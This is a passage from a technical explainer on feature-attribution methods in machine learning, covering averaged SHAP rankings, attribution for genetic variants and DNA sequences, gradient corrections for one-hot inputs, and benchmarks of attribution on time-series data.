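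Averaging absolute values has a different problem. For example, a health model might score 1,000 patients, 20 of whom have an abnormal potassium reading. That reading raises the risk score by 5 points for ten of them and lowers it by 5 for the other ten. Potassium's attribution is zero for everyone else. Pulse raises the score by 0.1 points for half of the 1,000 patients and lowers it by 0.1 for the other half.

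| Summary of the scores | Potassium | Pulse |
|---|---|---|
| Signed mean | 0 | 0 |
| Mean absolute value | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Root mean square | 0.71 | 0.1 |
| Range | 10 | 0.2 |
| Distance from 5th to 95th percentile | 0 | 0.2 |

Potassium and pulse tie on the usual measure, although potassium dominates the prediction for 2 per cent of patients and pulse has little effect on anyone's. Potassium ranks far ahead by range, but it ranks last by percentile distance because only 1 per cent of patients lie in each tail of its attributions.

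### Capital gains and blood counts

Okeson, Caruana and colleagues interviewed ten machine-learning developers for *Summarize with Caution* (2021). All ten used the mean-absolute ranking somewhere in their work, and some already knew that it could miss rare features with large effects.

To see how much the choice of summary matters, the researchers trained two models and computed SHAP scores for all the training rows. One model predicted high incomes from the Adult Income table. The other was a survival model that used data from NHANES, a health study with blood tests and blood pressure readings, to predict the risk of death. They then ranked the features by the scores' mean absolute value, by their range, by the distance from their 5th to their 95th percentile, and by how often a feature was among a person's top three.

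In the income model, capital loss ranked eighth by mean absolute value but second by range, because a few people had extremely high losses. Capital gain ranked third by mean absolute value, averaging 0.73 against 0.43 for weekly working hours. But it was among the top three features for only 20 per cent of people, compared with 34 per cent for working hours.

In the health model, red and white blood cell counts both had a large range of attribution scores, but only the white count ranked highly by percentile distance. This suggests that outliers produced the red count's range. The health example above is a reason not to dismiss red counts on that evidence, because percentile distance ignores the outer tenth of the scores, and with it any small group of patients for whom the feature matters.

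Okeson and colleagues showed seven of the developers the usual ranking first and then all four rankings. Five of them looked for features whose rank changed, either to learn about the model or as a first step in debugging it. While exploring the top-three ranking, one developer found a group of patients with diastolic blood pressure readings below 20, which were probably missing or mistyped values. The participants also became less certain that they understood the model, and worried about how long the comparison would take. Since everyone saw the single ranking first, they may have noticed some things later because they had looked at the same model for longer.

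### Genetic variants linked to schizophrenia

Averages matter more in genetics, where researchers may use them to decide which of several hundred thousand columns to study at all. In *Interpreting artificial neural networks to detect genome-wide association signals for complex traits*, Yelmen, Alver and colleagues (2026) trained networks on 290,522 genetic variants from 1,814 people in the Estonian Biobank with schizophrenia or a related disorder and 7,325 without. Each variant is a fixed position in the genome where people differ by a single letter, so it makes an ordinary table column. They coded the three possible genotypes as −1, 0 and 1, where 0 means a person has one copy of each version.

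A standard genome-wide association study tests the variants one at a time with a linear model. Yelmen and colleagues hoped that a network would also pick up interactions, and that attributions would reveal which variants it used. They compared three scores for variant j in person x:

- Saliency: |∂f(x)/∂xⱼ|
- Integrated gradients, from a baseline of zero at every position
- Permutation: |f(x) − f(x⁽ʲ⁾)|, where x⁽ʲ⁾ is the same person with a random value for variant j

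With the zero baseline, anyone who has one copy of each version at a position scores zero there. Yelmen and colleagues also tried the average genotype as a baseline, but in preliminary tests they found more true signals and fewer false ones with the zero baseline.

They turned the scores for people into scores for variants in four steps:

1. For each person with the disorder, take absolute values and divide by their total, so that each person's scores sum to 1.
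2. Average each variant's shares over those people.
3. Repeat with ten networks that differ only in their random starting point.
4. Average over the ten networks, multiply by the fraction of networks in which the variant passed a threshold, and keep the variant if the result still passes.

About 29 variants scored above the strict threshold, the 99.99th percentile, and about 145 scored above the relaxed one, the 99.95th. Step 1 stops a few people with large gradients from dominating the average. Step 4 removes variants that scored highly in only one or two networks. Neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together, so different networks often gave high scores to different members of the same group. The researchers therefore counted closely correlated variants as one signal.

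Even ten networks can all learn the same chance pattern, because they train on the same people. Yelmen and colleagues therefore trained ten more networks on shuffled diagnoses and used their average scores to estimate how high a score could get by chance.

For a test with known answers, they kept the real genotypes and simulated the trait. They chose 100 or 1,000 causal variants at random, gave each effect a random strength, and added noise with one, two or three times the variance of the genetic part. Half of the causal variants acted alone, through what the researchers call dominant and recessive effects, and the other half acted through products of two or three variants, such as β·x₁·x₂. They counted a detected signal as correct if it lay within 100,000 DNA letters of a causal variant.

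With the strict threshold, integrated gradients produced fewer false positives than the other two scores, and it was the only one whose chance scores were regular enough to yield p-values. Yelmen and colleagues therefore compared it with logistic regression, REGENIE (a standard association tool) and DeepCOMBI, an earlier method based on neural networks. In most settings integrated gradients had the best precision, meaning that a larger share of the variants it found were causal. But it found fewer causal variants than logistic regression or DeepCOMBI, and all the methods had low recall.

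The networks had no particular advantage in detecting interactions, since integrated gradients and logistic regression both found mainly the interacting variants, in similar proportions. This is probably because the simulated products have a large linear part. If 81 per cent of people have the value −1 at the second variant, 18 per cent have 0 and 1 per cent have 1, the variant's mean is −0.8, and β·x₁·x₂ behaves on average like −0.8·β·x₁, which a linear test can detect. Yelmen and colleagues suggest that the variants that act alone are harder to find because their effect vanishes for some genotypes. In their printed formulas, the dominant and recessive effects are identical. Both are β for genotype 1 and zero for the other two, because multiplying β by a genotype of 0 gives 0.

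On the real schizophrenia data, integrated gradients found one region of the genome with the strict threshold and seven with the relaxed one. Logistic regression and REGENIE found none. Three of the seven regions contain variants correlated with those linked to schizophrenia in earlier studies, whereas a randomly chosen variant has about a 5 per cent chance of such a correlation. Some regions contain several variants, which makes a match more likely, but the overlap is still higher than expected by luck.

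It is unclear how much of this comes from nonlinear effects. In the study's 2024 preprint, logistic regression predicted the diagnosis slightly better than the networks did, and both predicted poorly. The seven regions are candidates that need testing in another population, as Yelmen and colleagues recommend.

### What a small average slope guarantees

For one kind of average there is a theorem. Take the mean squared gradient of a feature,

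νᵢ = E[(∂f(X)/∂xᵢ)²]

and recall the total Sobol index Tᵢ, the share of the output's variance that would remain, on average, if one knew every feature except Xᵢ. Sobol’ and Kucherenko (2009), in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures and their link with global sensitivity indices*, proved that

Tᵢ ≤ νᵢ / (π² · Var(f)) if the features are uniform between 0 and 1

Tᵢ ≤ σᵢ² · νᵢ / Var(f) if Xᵢ is normal with variance σᵢ²

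The features must be independent, and both f and its derivative must have a finite mean square. The function also can't have jumps, because its derivative doesn't capture them.

The proof for uniform features separates the output into a part u that involves xᵢ and a part that doesn't, arranged so that u averages zero over xᵢ whatever the other features are. The variance of u is then Tᵢ · Var(f). A smooth function of one variable that averages zero has to cross zero somewhere, and can only get far from zero by being steep. The exact statement is

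∫u² dxᵢ ≤ (1/π²) · ∫(∂u/∂xᵢ)² dxᵢ

and averaging both sides over the other features gives the bound. Lamboni, Iooss and colleagues (2012), in *Derivative-based global sensitivity measures*, extended it to a wide class of continuous distributions, each with its own constant in place of 1/π² or σᵢ².

If a table's columns are independent, standardised and normal, and one column's mean squared gradient is 1 per cent of the output's variance, then that column's total index (its share of the variance, including interactions) is at most 1 per cent. For f = x₁·x₂ with such columns, each feature's signed gradient averages zero, but its mean squared gradient and total index are both 1, so the bound is exact.

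The guarantee works in one direction only. A ripple of 0.01·sin(100x) on a uniform feature has a mean squared slope of about 0.5, half that of the straight line f = x, but less than a thousandth of its variance. Sobol’ and Kucherenko give an example with four features:

f = Σ (xᵢ − ½) + 50·(x₁ − ½)·(x₂ − ½)⁵

The first two features each have a total index of 0.289, and the other two each have 0.237. But the mean squared gradients are 1.22, 3.26, 1 and 1, so x₂ appears to matter more than the other three together. Kucherenko and Iooss (2014), in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures*, conclude that the two rankings are similar only for linear or nearly linear models.

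The bound can also be too loose to help. No index can exceed 1, but in a test function with 20 inputs, Lamboni and colleagues found a bound of 7.98 for an input whose total index was 0.165. For several inputs with almost no effect, however, the bound was between 0 and 0.014, low enough to justify dropping them.

The theorem requires squaring the gradients before averaging them. The mean absolute gradient, which is closer to common practice, gives a similar guarantee only if one also knows the largest absolute gradient anywhere, because a small average can include a few rows with very large gradients.

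Real tables often break the assumptions. The genotype data break two, because neighbouring variants are correlated and each variant has only three values. A network's output can be flat at −1, 0 and 1 but rise between them, so a variant can change the prediction even though its gradient is zero at every data point. The same can happen with one-hot columns.

### Unused features and zero SHAP scores

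SHAP needs no derivatives, but a small average SHAP score doesn't guarantee that a model ignores a feature either. Suppose two yes-or-no columns agree in every row, with half the rows (0, 0) and half (1, 1). A model outputs 0 for (0, 0) and 1 for (1, 1). It also outputs 2 for (0, 1) and 1 for (1, 0), though these inputs never occur in the data.

The marginal version of SHAP fills in unknown columns without regard to the known ones. In a (0, 0) row, revealing the first column before the second raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1, while revealing it after the second lowers the expected output from 0.5 to 0. The two shifts cancel, so the column's score is zero, and the same happens in the (1, 1) rows. The first column's average absolute SHAP score is therefore zero, although changing it from 0 to 1 in a (0, 0) row would raise the output by 1.

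Dropping that column would do little harm, because the second contains the same information. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) gives a worse case, in which the data lie on a ring in the plane. The first feature's SHAP score is zero at every point on the ring, but the second feature alone doesn't determine the output there. The cause is again the model's output on points that aren't in the data.

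To fix this, they shuffle each column separately before computing the SHAP scores. They proved that if a feature's average absolute score is small on the shuffled table, removing the feature changes the output little. The result also holds for Kernel SHAP, regardless of how well it approximates the true Shapley values. In the two-column example, shuffling raises the first column's average from 0 to 0.25.

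Many shuffled rows are off-distribution, so a column can score highly because of how the model handles combinations of values that never occur. This makes the method safer for discarding features than for ranking those that remain.

### Averages don't depend on the right answers

Averaged attributions still ignore the true outcomes, unlike permutation importance. Let the outcome be b·x plus noise, and let the model predict w·x. Shuffling x raises the expected squared error by

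2 · b · w · Var(x)

With w = 2 and a standard normal x, the mean absolute SHAP score is 1.6 for any b. The permutation importance is 8 if b is 2 and −4 if b is −1. It is negative in the second case because the model uses the feature in the wrong direction, so shuffling the feature improves the predictions. This could happen when a hospital applies a model to a new group of patients, and averaging the attributions would not reveal it.

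Despite its name, the permutation score in the genotype study belongs with the attributions, because it measures the change in the prediction. Yelmen and colleagues chose this over the change in accuracy because each variant has too small an effect to shift accuracy noticeably. With this choice, a variant that the network had merely memorised could score well on all three measures, so their argument relies heavily on the networks trained on shuffled diagnoses.

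### Importance within regions

If different rows depend on different features, an analyst can average over groups of similar rows instead of the whole table. Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues (2019), in *Global Explanations of Neural Networks*, group rows whose attributions rank the features similarly, and report one typical attribution per group. They simulated data in which feature A determined the class for half of the rows and feature B for the other half. A single average would have rated the features about equal. Applying their method to LIME scores for 2,000 rows, they found a group of 953 in which A had 93 per cent of the importance and a group of 1,047 in which B had 95 per cent. On a table of mushrooms, they found three groups with nearly the same leading features, so a single ranking would have lost little information.

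Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, object to building groups from SHAP or LIME scores, because those scores can already mix up the regions. Their example is

f = x₁ + x₂ if x₆ ≤ 0, and x₃ + x₄ if x₆ > 0

with every feature uniform between −1 and 1. Consider a row with x₁ = 0.2, x₃ = 0.8, x₆ = −0.5 and zeros elsewhere. The output is 0.2, and small changes to x₃ do nothing. But some of the orders that SHAP averages over reveal x₃ before x₆, when the other formula might still apply. As a result x₃ scores 0.2 and x₁ only 0.15. The score for x₃ is a correct Shapley value, but a reader who takes it to mean that the model used x₃ for this row would be wrong.

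Their own method, R-LOCO, applies leave-one-covariate-out importance within regions:

1. Train one model on all the features, and another without each feature in turn.
2. For each row, record how much worse the prediction becomes without each feature.
3. Group the rows with similar lists of losses.
4. Give every row the average losses of its group, and assign new rows to the nearest group.

Amoukou and Brunel tested it on the formula above and on two harder ones, one with curved effects and one with interactions. They counted how many of the features active in a row's region appeared among the method's top choices, leaving aside the features that define the regions:

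| Method | Linear pieces | Curved pieces | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-LOCO | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Leave-one-covariate-out, whole table | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| LIME | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| SHAP | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.44 |

The comparison probably exaggerates SHAP's weakness. In the first formula, exact Shapley values give an active feature three quarters of its value and an inactive one a quarter. Calculating the score directly from those weights gives about 0.80, so mixing between regions can't by itself explain a result of 0.41. The plain gradient, which Amoukou and Brunel didn't include, would have scored 1 on all three formulas, since an inactive feature has a slope of zero. Unlike the gradient, R-LOCO also works for boosted trees, which have no useful slopes.

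R-LOCO depends on finding the right groups. For f = x₂ · sign(x₁), leaving out either feature causes the same squared loss in both regions, so the method can't separate the regions. Amoukou and Brunel suggest also recording the sign of the change in prediction. On a diabetes table, they replaced each method's top features with zeros, and predictions got worst when the features were chosen by R-LOCO. That test scores methods by loss of accuracy, which R-LOCO also measures and SHAP doesn't.

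### Adding direction to a global ranking

Taking absolute values also removes the direction of each effect. *φ-Table* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) adds columns to the usual SHAP ranking. It fits a linear regression to the model's predictions, using only the features with the highest mean absolute SHAP scores. Next to each SHAP score, the table lists the regression coefficient, its standard error, a confidence interval and a p-value. For the table as a whole, it reports fidelity, which is the share of the variance in the model's predictions that the regression reproduces, and stability, which measures how little the coefficients change when the analyst resamples the rows.

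The extra columns are useful because an important feature may have no overall direction. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent standard normal features, and let

f = (x₁² − 1) + x₂

The mean absolute SHAP scores are 0.97 for x₁ and 0.80 for x₂, so x₁ ranks first. Yet its regression coefficient is zero, because high and low values of x₁ both raise the output. The regression's fidelity is one third, which suggests it misses most of what the model does.

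Kim and colleagues built φ-tables for random forests trained on seven public datasets. In the results below, a feature has a clear direction if its confidence interval excludes zero.

| Dataset | Features with a clear direction | Fidelity | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power plant output | 100% | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Air quality | 81% | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Energy efficiency | 88% | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| California house prices | 88% | 0.80 | 0.64 |
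| Airfoil noise | 100% | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| Concrete strength | 98% | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| Bike rentals | 64% | 0.40 | 0.89 |

For the power plant, a list of signed coefficients describes the forest well. For bike rentals, more than a third of the top features have no clear direction, and the regression reproduces only 40 per cent of the variance. A reader who saw only the SHAP ranking could not tell these two cases apart.

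The house-price regression fits fairly well, but resampling changed its coefficients by an average of 65 per cent of their overall size, compared with 1 per cent for the power-plant regression. Strongly correlated columns can cause this, because a regression can shift weight from one to the other with little change in fit. Kim and colleagues prove that when two columns have a correlation of ρ, a small error in the data can grow by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ) in the coefficients, which is 100 when ρ is 0.99.

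The confidence intervals leave out some uncertainty because they treat the choice of top features as fixed, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, and also treat the model as fixed. Retraining the forest could change both the ranking and the coefficients. The genotype study accounted for variation between training runs by training ten networks.

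## DNA sequences: gradients of inputs that are either zero or one

Neural networks take numbers as input, so geneticists turn each letter of a DNA sequence into four numbers, one each for A, C, G and T. The number for the letter present is 1 and the other three are 0, so G becomes (0, 0, 1, 0). Analysts use the same one-hot encoding for categories in tables. The four numbers at each position therefore always add up to 1.

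The gradient doesn't respect that rule. Its entry for G is the rate at which the output would change if G's number rose slightly above 1 while the other three stayed at 0. No DNA sequence looks like that, so training never constrained the network's output there. To see how much freedom this leaves, take any trained network and add

c · (x_A + x_C + x_G + x_T − 1)

to its output. The bracket is zero for every real letter, so the network's predictions stay the same for every possible sequence. But all four entries of the gradient rise by c. Two networks that agree on all DNA can therefore have very different saliency maps.

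In 2016, Shrikumar and colleagues had already noticed the problem in a network's weights. Subtracting the same amount from all four weights that a first-layer unit applies to a position, and adding it to the unit's constant term, doesn't change the unit's output. They advised subtracting the mean of the four weights before computing any scores.

### Subtracting the mean from the gradient

Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023), in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, apply the same subtraction to the gradient itself. Their argument is geometric. The four numbers at one position are a point in four-dimensional space, and the points whose coordinates sum to 1 form a flat three-dimensional surface. The gradient is the sum of a part that runs along this surface and a part that points straight off it. The off-surface part is the same for all four letters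 and equals the mean of the four entries, so the correction is

corrected g_b = g_b − (g_A + g_C + g_G + g_T) / 4

for each letter b. Here are two positions with invented gradients:

| | A | C | G | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 (letter present: G), gradient | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Position 1, corrected | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Position 2 (letter present: T), gradient | −0.4 | −0.3 | −0.5 | 0.4 |
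| Position 2, corrected | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.3 | 0.6 |

Gradient × input keeps only the entry for the letter present, since the other inputs are zero. The correction lowers the score for the G at position 1 from 1.0 to 0.2 and raises the score for the T at position 2 from 0.4 to 0.6, which reverses their order. The lower score for G makes sense, because all four letters have steep slopes at position 1 and it matters little which of them is there. Going by these slopes, replacing G with T would lower the output by only 0.4. The correction doesn't change this difference, because it shifts the slopes for both letters by the same amount.

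Adding up the absolute values of all four entries, regardless of which letter is present, has the same problem. *Machine learning reveals sequence and genomic context features underlying Alu-specific effects* scores DNA this way without subtracting the mean. In the example, position 1 would score 3.2 and position 2 would score 1.6, but after subtracting the mean they would score 0.6 and 1.2.

### Sequences with planted motifs

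A motif is a short DNA pattern that a particular protein binds to. Majdandzic and colleagues tested the correction on 20,000 artificial sequences of 200 letters, with known motifs planted in random DNA. The positive sequences contained three to five motifs drawn from the binding patterns of five proteins. For the negative sequences, the pool also included 100 unrelated motifs. They trained a shallow and a deep convolutional network, with two versions of each, one using ReLUs in the first layer and the other using exponential functions, and repeated the training 50 times from different random weights.

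The correction consistently brought the plain gradient, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and expected gradients closer to the planted motifs. Majdandzic and colleagues call the improvement substantial. In an earlier version of the work, *Statistical correction of input gradients for black box models* (2021), Majdandzic and Koo ran almost the same test and called the gain "small, but significant". They explained that most gradients already lay close to the surface, with a typical angle of about 25 degrees.

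That angle limits the possible gain. One of their measures was cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of scores are proportional. At any one position, the correction can raise it by at most 1 − cos(angle), which is 0.09 at 25 degrees and 0.5 at 60 degrees. In the 2023 tests, only about 5 to 15 per cent of positions had angles above 60 degrees. (Position 1 in the table above has an angle of 79 degrees, which makes it an extreme case.)

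The cosine measure was also bound to favour the correction. Majdandzic and colleagues defined the true scores to sum to zero at each position, so those scores have no off-surface part. Removing that part from the gradient makes the gradient shorter without changing its overlap with the true scores, so any positive cosine similarity has to rise. Their other two measures are better evidence because the algebra didn't guarantee an improvement on them. Both test whether the letters inside motifs score higher than the letters outside them.

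They also found that larger random starting weights led to larger off-surface gradients. This fits their explanation that training leaves the off-surface slopes largely unconstrained.

On real data from experiments on protein binding and DNA accessibility, the corrected maps usually looked cleaner and rarely worse. But for several of these models, Majdandzic and colleagues chose the published examples for their large angles and compelling improvement, so the pictures don't show a typical result.

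### Mutating every letter

The direct alternative to gradients is to change a letter and run the network again, which geneticists call in silico mutagenesis. Every altered sequence is valid DNA, so the network's behaviour on other inputs can't affect the result and no correction is needed.

Scanning a sequence this way takes three predictions for each letter. For one promoter (a stretch of DNA that switches a gene on), *Sequence–activity mapping and model-guided engineering of the phenol-responsive DmpR–Po σ54 promoter* reports scanning 1,000 sequences of 156 letters, which took 468,000 mutants. In *Fine-tuning sequence to function deep learning models on large-scale proteomic data*, the input for each gene is 49,152 letters long, so each gene needs more than 147,000 predictions.

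Sasse, Chikina and Mostafavi (2024), in *Quick and effective approximation of in silico saturation mutagenesis experiments*, showed that the corrected gradient is a cheap estimate of the same thing. The derivation takes three steps:

1. Replacing letter a with letter b lowers one input from 1 to 0 and raises another from 0 to 1. If the slopes stayed constant along the way, the output would change by g_b − g_a.
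2. To score the letter present, geneticists take the network's output for the real sequence and subtract the average output over all four possible letters at that position. *Decoding exon inclusion in the human brain reveals more divergent splicing mechanisms* defines its mutagenesis score this way.
3. Putting the estimates from step 1 into step 2 gives g_a minus the mean of the four entries, which is the corrected gradient.

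This is a better reason for the correction than noise removal, because it gives the corrected number a meaning. At position 1, the 0.2 for G estimates how much higher the output is with G than with the average of the four letters.

Sasse and colleagues compared the estimate with mutagenesis scores on 9,158 sequences, using a network that predicts DNA accessibility in 81 cell types. The average correlation was 0.7, and it was lower for the uncorrected gradient. Retraining the network from different random weights changed the scores more than using the estimate did, since mutagenesis scores from two training runs had a correlation of only 0.58. For 1,000 sequences of 1,000 letters, mutagenesis took about 40 minutes and the gradient took 11 seconds.

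The estimate fails where the slopes change between one letter and another. During training, its correlation with mutagenesis peaked at 0.85, then fell to 0.71 as the network reached its best predictions. Sasse and colleagues suspect that the network had started to learn nonlinear effects. If so, the estimate is least reliable for nonlinear effects, which are the reason to use a deep network.

### Points between the letters

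Real letters occupy only four points on the flat surface that Majdandzic and colleagues treat as the region where the data constrain the network. A position that is half G and half T satisfies the sum-to-one rule but never appears in the training data. Subtracting the mean removes one direction the data don't support but leaves slopes towards mixtures like this. Koenen and Wright suspected that such slopes were why the plain gradient got the effects of simulated categories backwards.

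Integrated gradients average the slopes at many points on a path from a baseline to the sequence. The usual baseline for DNA is all zeros, which isn't a sequence, and the four numbers at each position sum to less than 1 until the end of the path. *miRBind2 enables sequence-only prediction of miRNA binding and transcript repression* uses a zero baseline for RNA. *A deep learning model captures position-specific effects of plant regulatory sequences* instead uses ten shuffled copies of each sequence as references. With shuffled copies, the four numbers sum to 1 along the whole path, but the points between its two ends are still mixtures of letters.

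*Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (November 2026) compared the usual straight-line path with a path through observed data, using a network trained on genetic variants. On the straight line, the average size of the gradient was 2.81 and its variance from step to step was 0.87. On the path through observed data, the figures were 1.12 and 0.09. The two paths also produced very different rankings of the variants. The straight-line ranking depends much more on inputs unlike any in the data, though the stable gradients on the other path don't prove that its ranking is right.

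### Scores that move with the motif

Even perfect scores for individual sequences don't add up to an importance for each position. A convolutional network applies the same pattern detectors all along the sequence, so it can recognise a motif almost anywhere. Shrikumar and colleagues trained one to recognise sequences of 200 letters that contain both GATA and CAGATG. If GATA starts at letter 20 in one sequence and at letter 120 in another, a good attribution marks letters 20 to 23 in the first and 120 to 123 in the second. Letter 20 of the second sequence is random background and should score about zero. (In their published example, gradient × input missed GATA altogether, while DeepLIFT found both patterns.)

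Suppose each sequence has four motifs of ten letters at random places. Each position then falls inside a motif in about a fifth of the sequences, so averaging the scores by position gives a nearly flat line. The schizophrenia study could average by column because each column was the same place in everyone's genome. Positions can also be comparable when researchers line up their sequences at a landmark, such as the start of a gene. Otherwise it makes more sense to average over occurrences of a motif.

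One score per letter can hide an effect even within a single sequence. Many newer networks predict a profile of measurements along the DNA, and the usual attribution first reduces that profile to one number. In *Positional interpretation of cis-regulatory code and nucleosome organization with deep learning models*, McAnany, Weilert and colleagues (2026) list corrected gradients among the current tools but score each letter's effect on each output position separately. They found that in fruit-fly embryos, a repeat of the letters CA makes the DNA less accessible in the middle and more accessible on both sides, and that these effects cancelled in the usual score. When they replaced 712 such repeats in the model's input, the dip in predicted accessibility flattened while the total barely changed.

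Attribution methods that avoid gradients can also miss the motif. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, tested five methods, including mutagenesis and integrated gradients, on networks that predict where five proteins bind. They took the stretch of DNA with the highest total score and measured its overlap with the known binding site. On the network they examined most closely, the median overlap was above one half for every method for CTCF, a protein with a long, distinctive motif. The median overlap was close to zero for SP1 and TBP, whose sites lie in regions rich in particular letters.

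Mutagenesis also failed on these two proteins, so off-surface gradients can't be the whole explanation. The network may have recognised the regions by their overall mix of letters. If so, an attribution that missed the motif would be faithful to the network but useless for finding the binding site. The deletion tests fit this reading, because masking the highest-scoring letters hardly changed the predictions for SP1 and TBP. Zhou and colleagues take that result as a sign that no method found what drives the predictions, but no short list of letters could capture the evidence if it is spread over the whole sequence.

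Few geneticists would notice such failures in their own work. Zhou and colleagues used a language model to survey 3,575 papers on interpretable machine learning in genomics, and found that 86 per cent used only one method.

### What a derivative means for "married"

A table with one-hot columns for single, married, divorced and widowed has the same constraint as DNA, since exactly one column must be 1 and the rest 0. For a married person, the derivative for the married column describes a rise from 1 to, say, 1.01. For a single person, it describes a rise from 0 to 0.01 while the single column stays at 1. Neither derivative means much alone, but subtracting the derivative for a person's current category from the derivative for another category estimates the effect of switching between them.

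Suppose the derivatives for one married person are 2.0 for single, 2.6 for married, 1.9 for divorced and 1.5 for widowed. Switching this person to single would lower the model's output by only about 0.6, although the derivative of 2.6 makes the output seem very sensitive to marriage. Subtracting the mean derivative, 2.0, also gives married a score of 0.6.

The correction therefore transfers to tables, with some adjustments:

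- The mean should cover only the columns that belong to one feature.
- With dummy encoding, the columns don't have to sum to 1, so there is no mean to subtract. Each derivative already estimates a difference from the dropped category.
- If the analyst has standardised the one-hot columns, their derivatives have different units. Dividing each by its column's standard deviation restores the original scale, and only then does it make sense to subtract the mean.
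- A plain mean counts rare categories as much as common ones. If 30 per cent of people are single, 50 per cent married, 15 per cent divorced and 5 per cent widowed, the weighted mean is 2.26 and married scores 0.34. That compares this person with the average person instead of the average category, which is another choice of baseline.

Subtracting the mean doesn't help with constraints that link different features. For example, the Adult Income table has a relationship column with the value "husband", so changing only a husband's marital status to single produces a row that contradicts itself.

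There is little need for the shortcut in most tables, though. With ten categorical columns of five categories each, trying every switch directly takes only 40 extra predictions per person, and this also works for decision trees.

### Clinical tables without category gradients

Some networks for tables don't use one-hot columns. Lotfian Delouee, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *From Latent Biomarkers to Clinical Rules*, a paper from September, use a transformer that gives each category a code and looks up a learned list of numbers, called an embedding, for that code. A code can't increase by a small amount, so they treat the gradient as undefined for categorical features. They score features in four steps:

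1. For each numeric feature, multiply the absolute slope by the absolute value. The slope is that of the network's internal description of the patient, not of its final prediction.
2. For every feature, including the categorical ones, take the attention weight, which measures how strongly the network draws on that feature when it summarises the patient.
3. Scale each set of scores to sum to 1, and average the two.
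4. Use the five highest-scoring features to build a small decision tree.

On five of six datasets, these rules predicted better than rules mined directly from the original features. That supports using the procedure to find useful rules, but it doesn't test whether the category scores are right. The review *Transformer models in genomics* warns that attention weights need not correspond to importance at all.

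The scaling can also favour numeric features. In a table with 2 numeric and 20 categorical columns, the two numeric columns share the whole gradient score, so each gets 0.5 on average. The average attention score is 1/22, or about 0.05. A typical numeric column therefore scores about 0.27 and a typical categorical column at most 0.05, whatever the network does.

We can still compute a gradient here, because the network is differentiable with respect to the embedding. If v_a and v_b are the embeddings of two categories and g is the gradient at v_a, then g · (v_b − v_a) estimates the effect of switching from a to b, just as g_b − g_a does for one-hot columns.

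The length of g is a poorer measure. *AttnGen* (Shabani Nia and Karkehabadi, 2026) uses it to score DNA letters, each represented in the network by 128 numbers. Differences between four letters span at most three dimensions, so the length also counts slopes in at least 125 directions in which changing the letter can't move the input. Subtracting the mean of the 128 numbers wouldn't remove these slopes, because the numbers don't stand for categories.

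## Hospital and synthetic time series: which variable mattered, and when

An intensive-care record with 32 measurements for each of 48 hours is a grid of 1,536 numbers, and an attribution for it is a grid of the same size. Each cell scores one variable at one hour, so a doctor can ask when a variable mattered as well as whether it did. Heart rate means the same thing in every record, as a column does in a table, but the third hour after admission can be a crisis for one patient and uneventful for another.

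### The right moment but nearly every variable

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, tested whether attribution methods could identify which variables mattered and when. They combined ten designs with seven random processes to make 70 synthetic datasets, in which each example was a grid of 50 variables by 50 time steps. In most datasets, they made chosen cells informative by adding 1 to them for one class and subtracting 1 for the other. Depending on the design, the informative cells covered a box in the middle of the grid, a box that moved between examples, a few variables or a short stretch of time.

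They trained two kinds of recurrent network (which read one time step after another), a temporal convolutional network (which slides filters along the time axis) and a transformer. They compared ten attribution methods with a random ranking. The methods included the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and sampled Shapley values. They reported results only for networks that classified more than 95 per cent of examples correctly.

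The methods often found the right time steps, but gave high scores to nearly every variable at those steps. The type of network affected the results more than the attribution method did. For one recurrent network, removing the highest-scoring input values reduced accuracy about as much as removing input values at random.

The attributions did pick out the informative cells when Ismail and colleagues treated each grid of the same data as an image and trained an ordinary convolutional network on it. They also worked when the researchers rearranged all the variables into one long series. The failure seems to come from having variables and time as separate dimensions, but Ismail and colleagues leave the exact mechanism open.

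The planted cells are an imperfect standard for judging attributions, because a network can classify well without using most of them. In the larger middle-box design, at least 875 of the 2,500 cells are informative. When the background is independent Gaussian noise with variance 1, averaging three of those cells would classify about 96 per cent of examples correctly. A faithful attribution could therefore leave hundreds of informative cells unmarked, and Ismail and colleagues acknowledge that a network may not need them all. High scores on uninformative cells are stronger evidence of a faulty attribution, unless the network had learned to use noise, as Katakam's networks probably had.

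### Two-step rescaling

Since the methods were better at finding the moment than the variable, Ismail and colleagues proposed scoring the two separately. Their temporal saliency rescaling works on top of any attribution method:

1. Compute the usual grid of attributions.
2. Set all variables at one time step to zero, recompute the grid, and add up the absolute changes in its cells. This total is the time step's score. Repeat for every time step.
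3. At each time step whose score passes a threshold, set one variable to zero, recompute the grid and add up the changes in the same way. This total is the variable's score.
4. Multiply the two scores to get the final score for that variable at that time step.

With the temporal convolutional network, rescaling raised the gradient's combined score for precision and recall from 0.33 to 0.40 on the middle-box data, and from 0.23 to 0.34 on the moving-box data. These were the best scores in that comparison, but they are still low. Rescaling is also slow. If ten of 50 time steps pass the threshold, one explanation takes 551 runs of the underlying method.

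The published algorithm is ambiguous about whether step 3 masks the variable at one time step, as in its description, or at every time step, as in its formula. Under the formula, a variable would have the same score at every time step that passed the threshold. All variables would then rise and fall together in the final grid, so the grid could not show that heart rate mattered early and lactate late.

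The rescaled scores measure changes in the attributions, which can differ from changes in the prediction. In a linear model, masking a cell never changes the plain gradient, so every rescaled score is zero, even for cells with large coefficients.

### When positive and negative effects cancel

Later methods for time series often learn which readings to mask, and they outperformed integrated gradients on hospital data in the usual deletion tests. Jang, Kim and Yang (2025) argue in *TIMING* that these tests were misleading. When a test removes all the top-scoring readings at once, the effect of removing one that raises the predicted risk can cancel the effect of removing one that lowers it.

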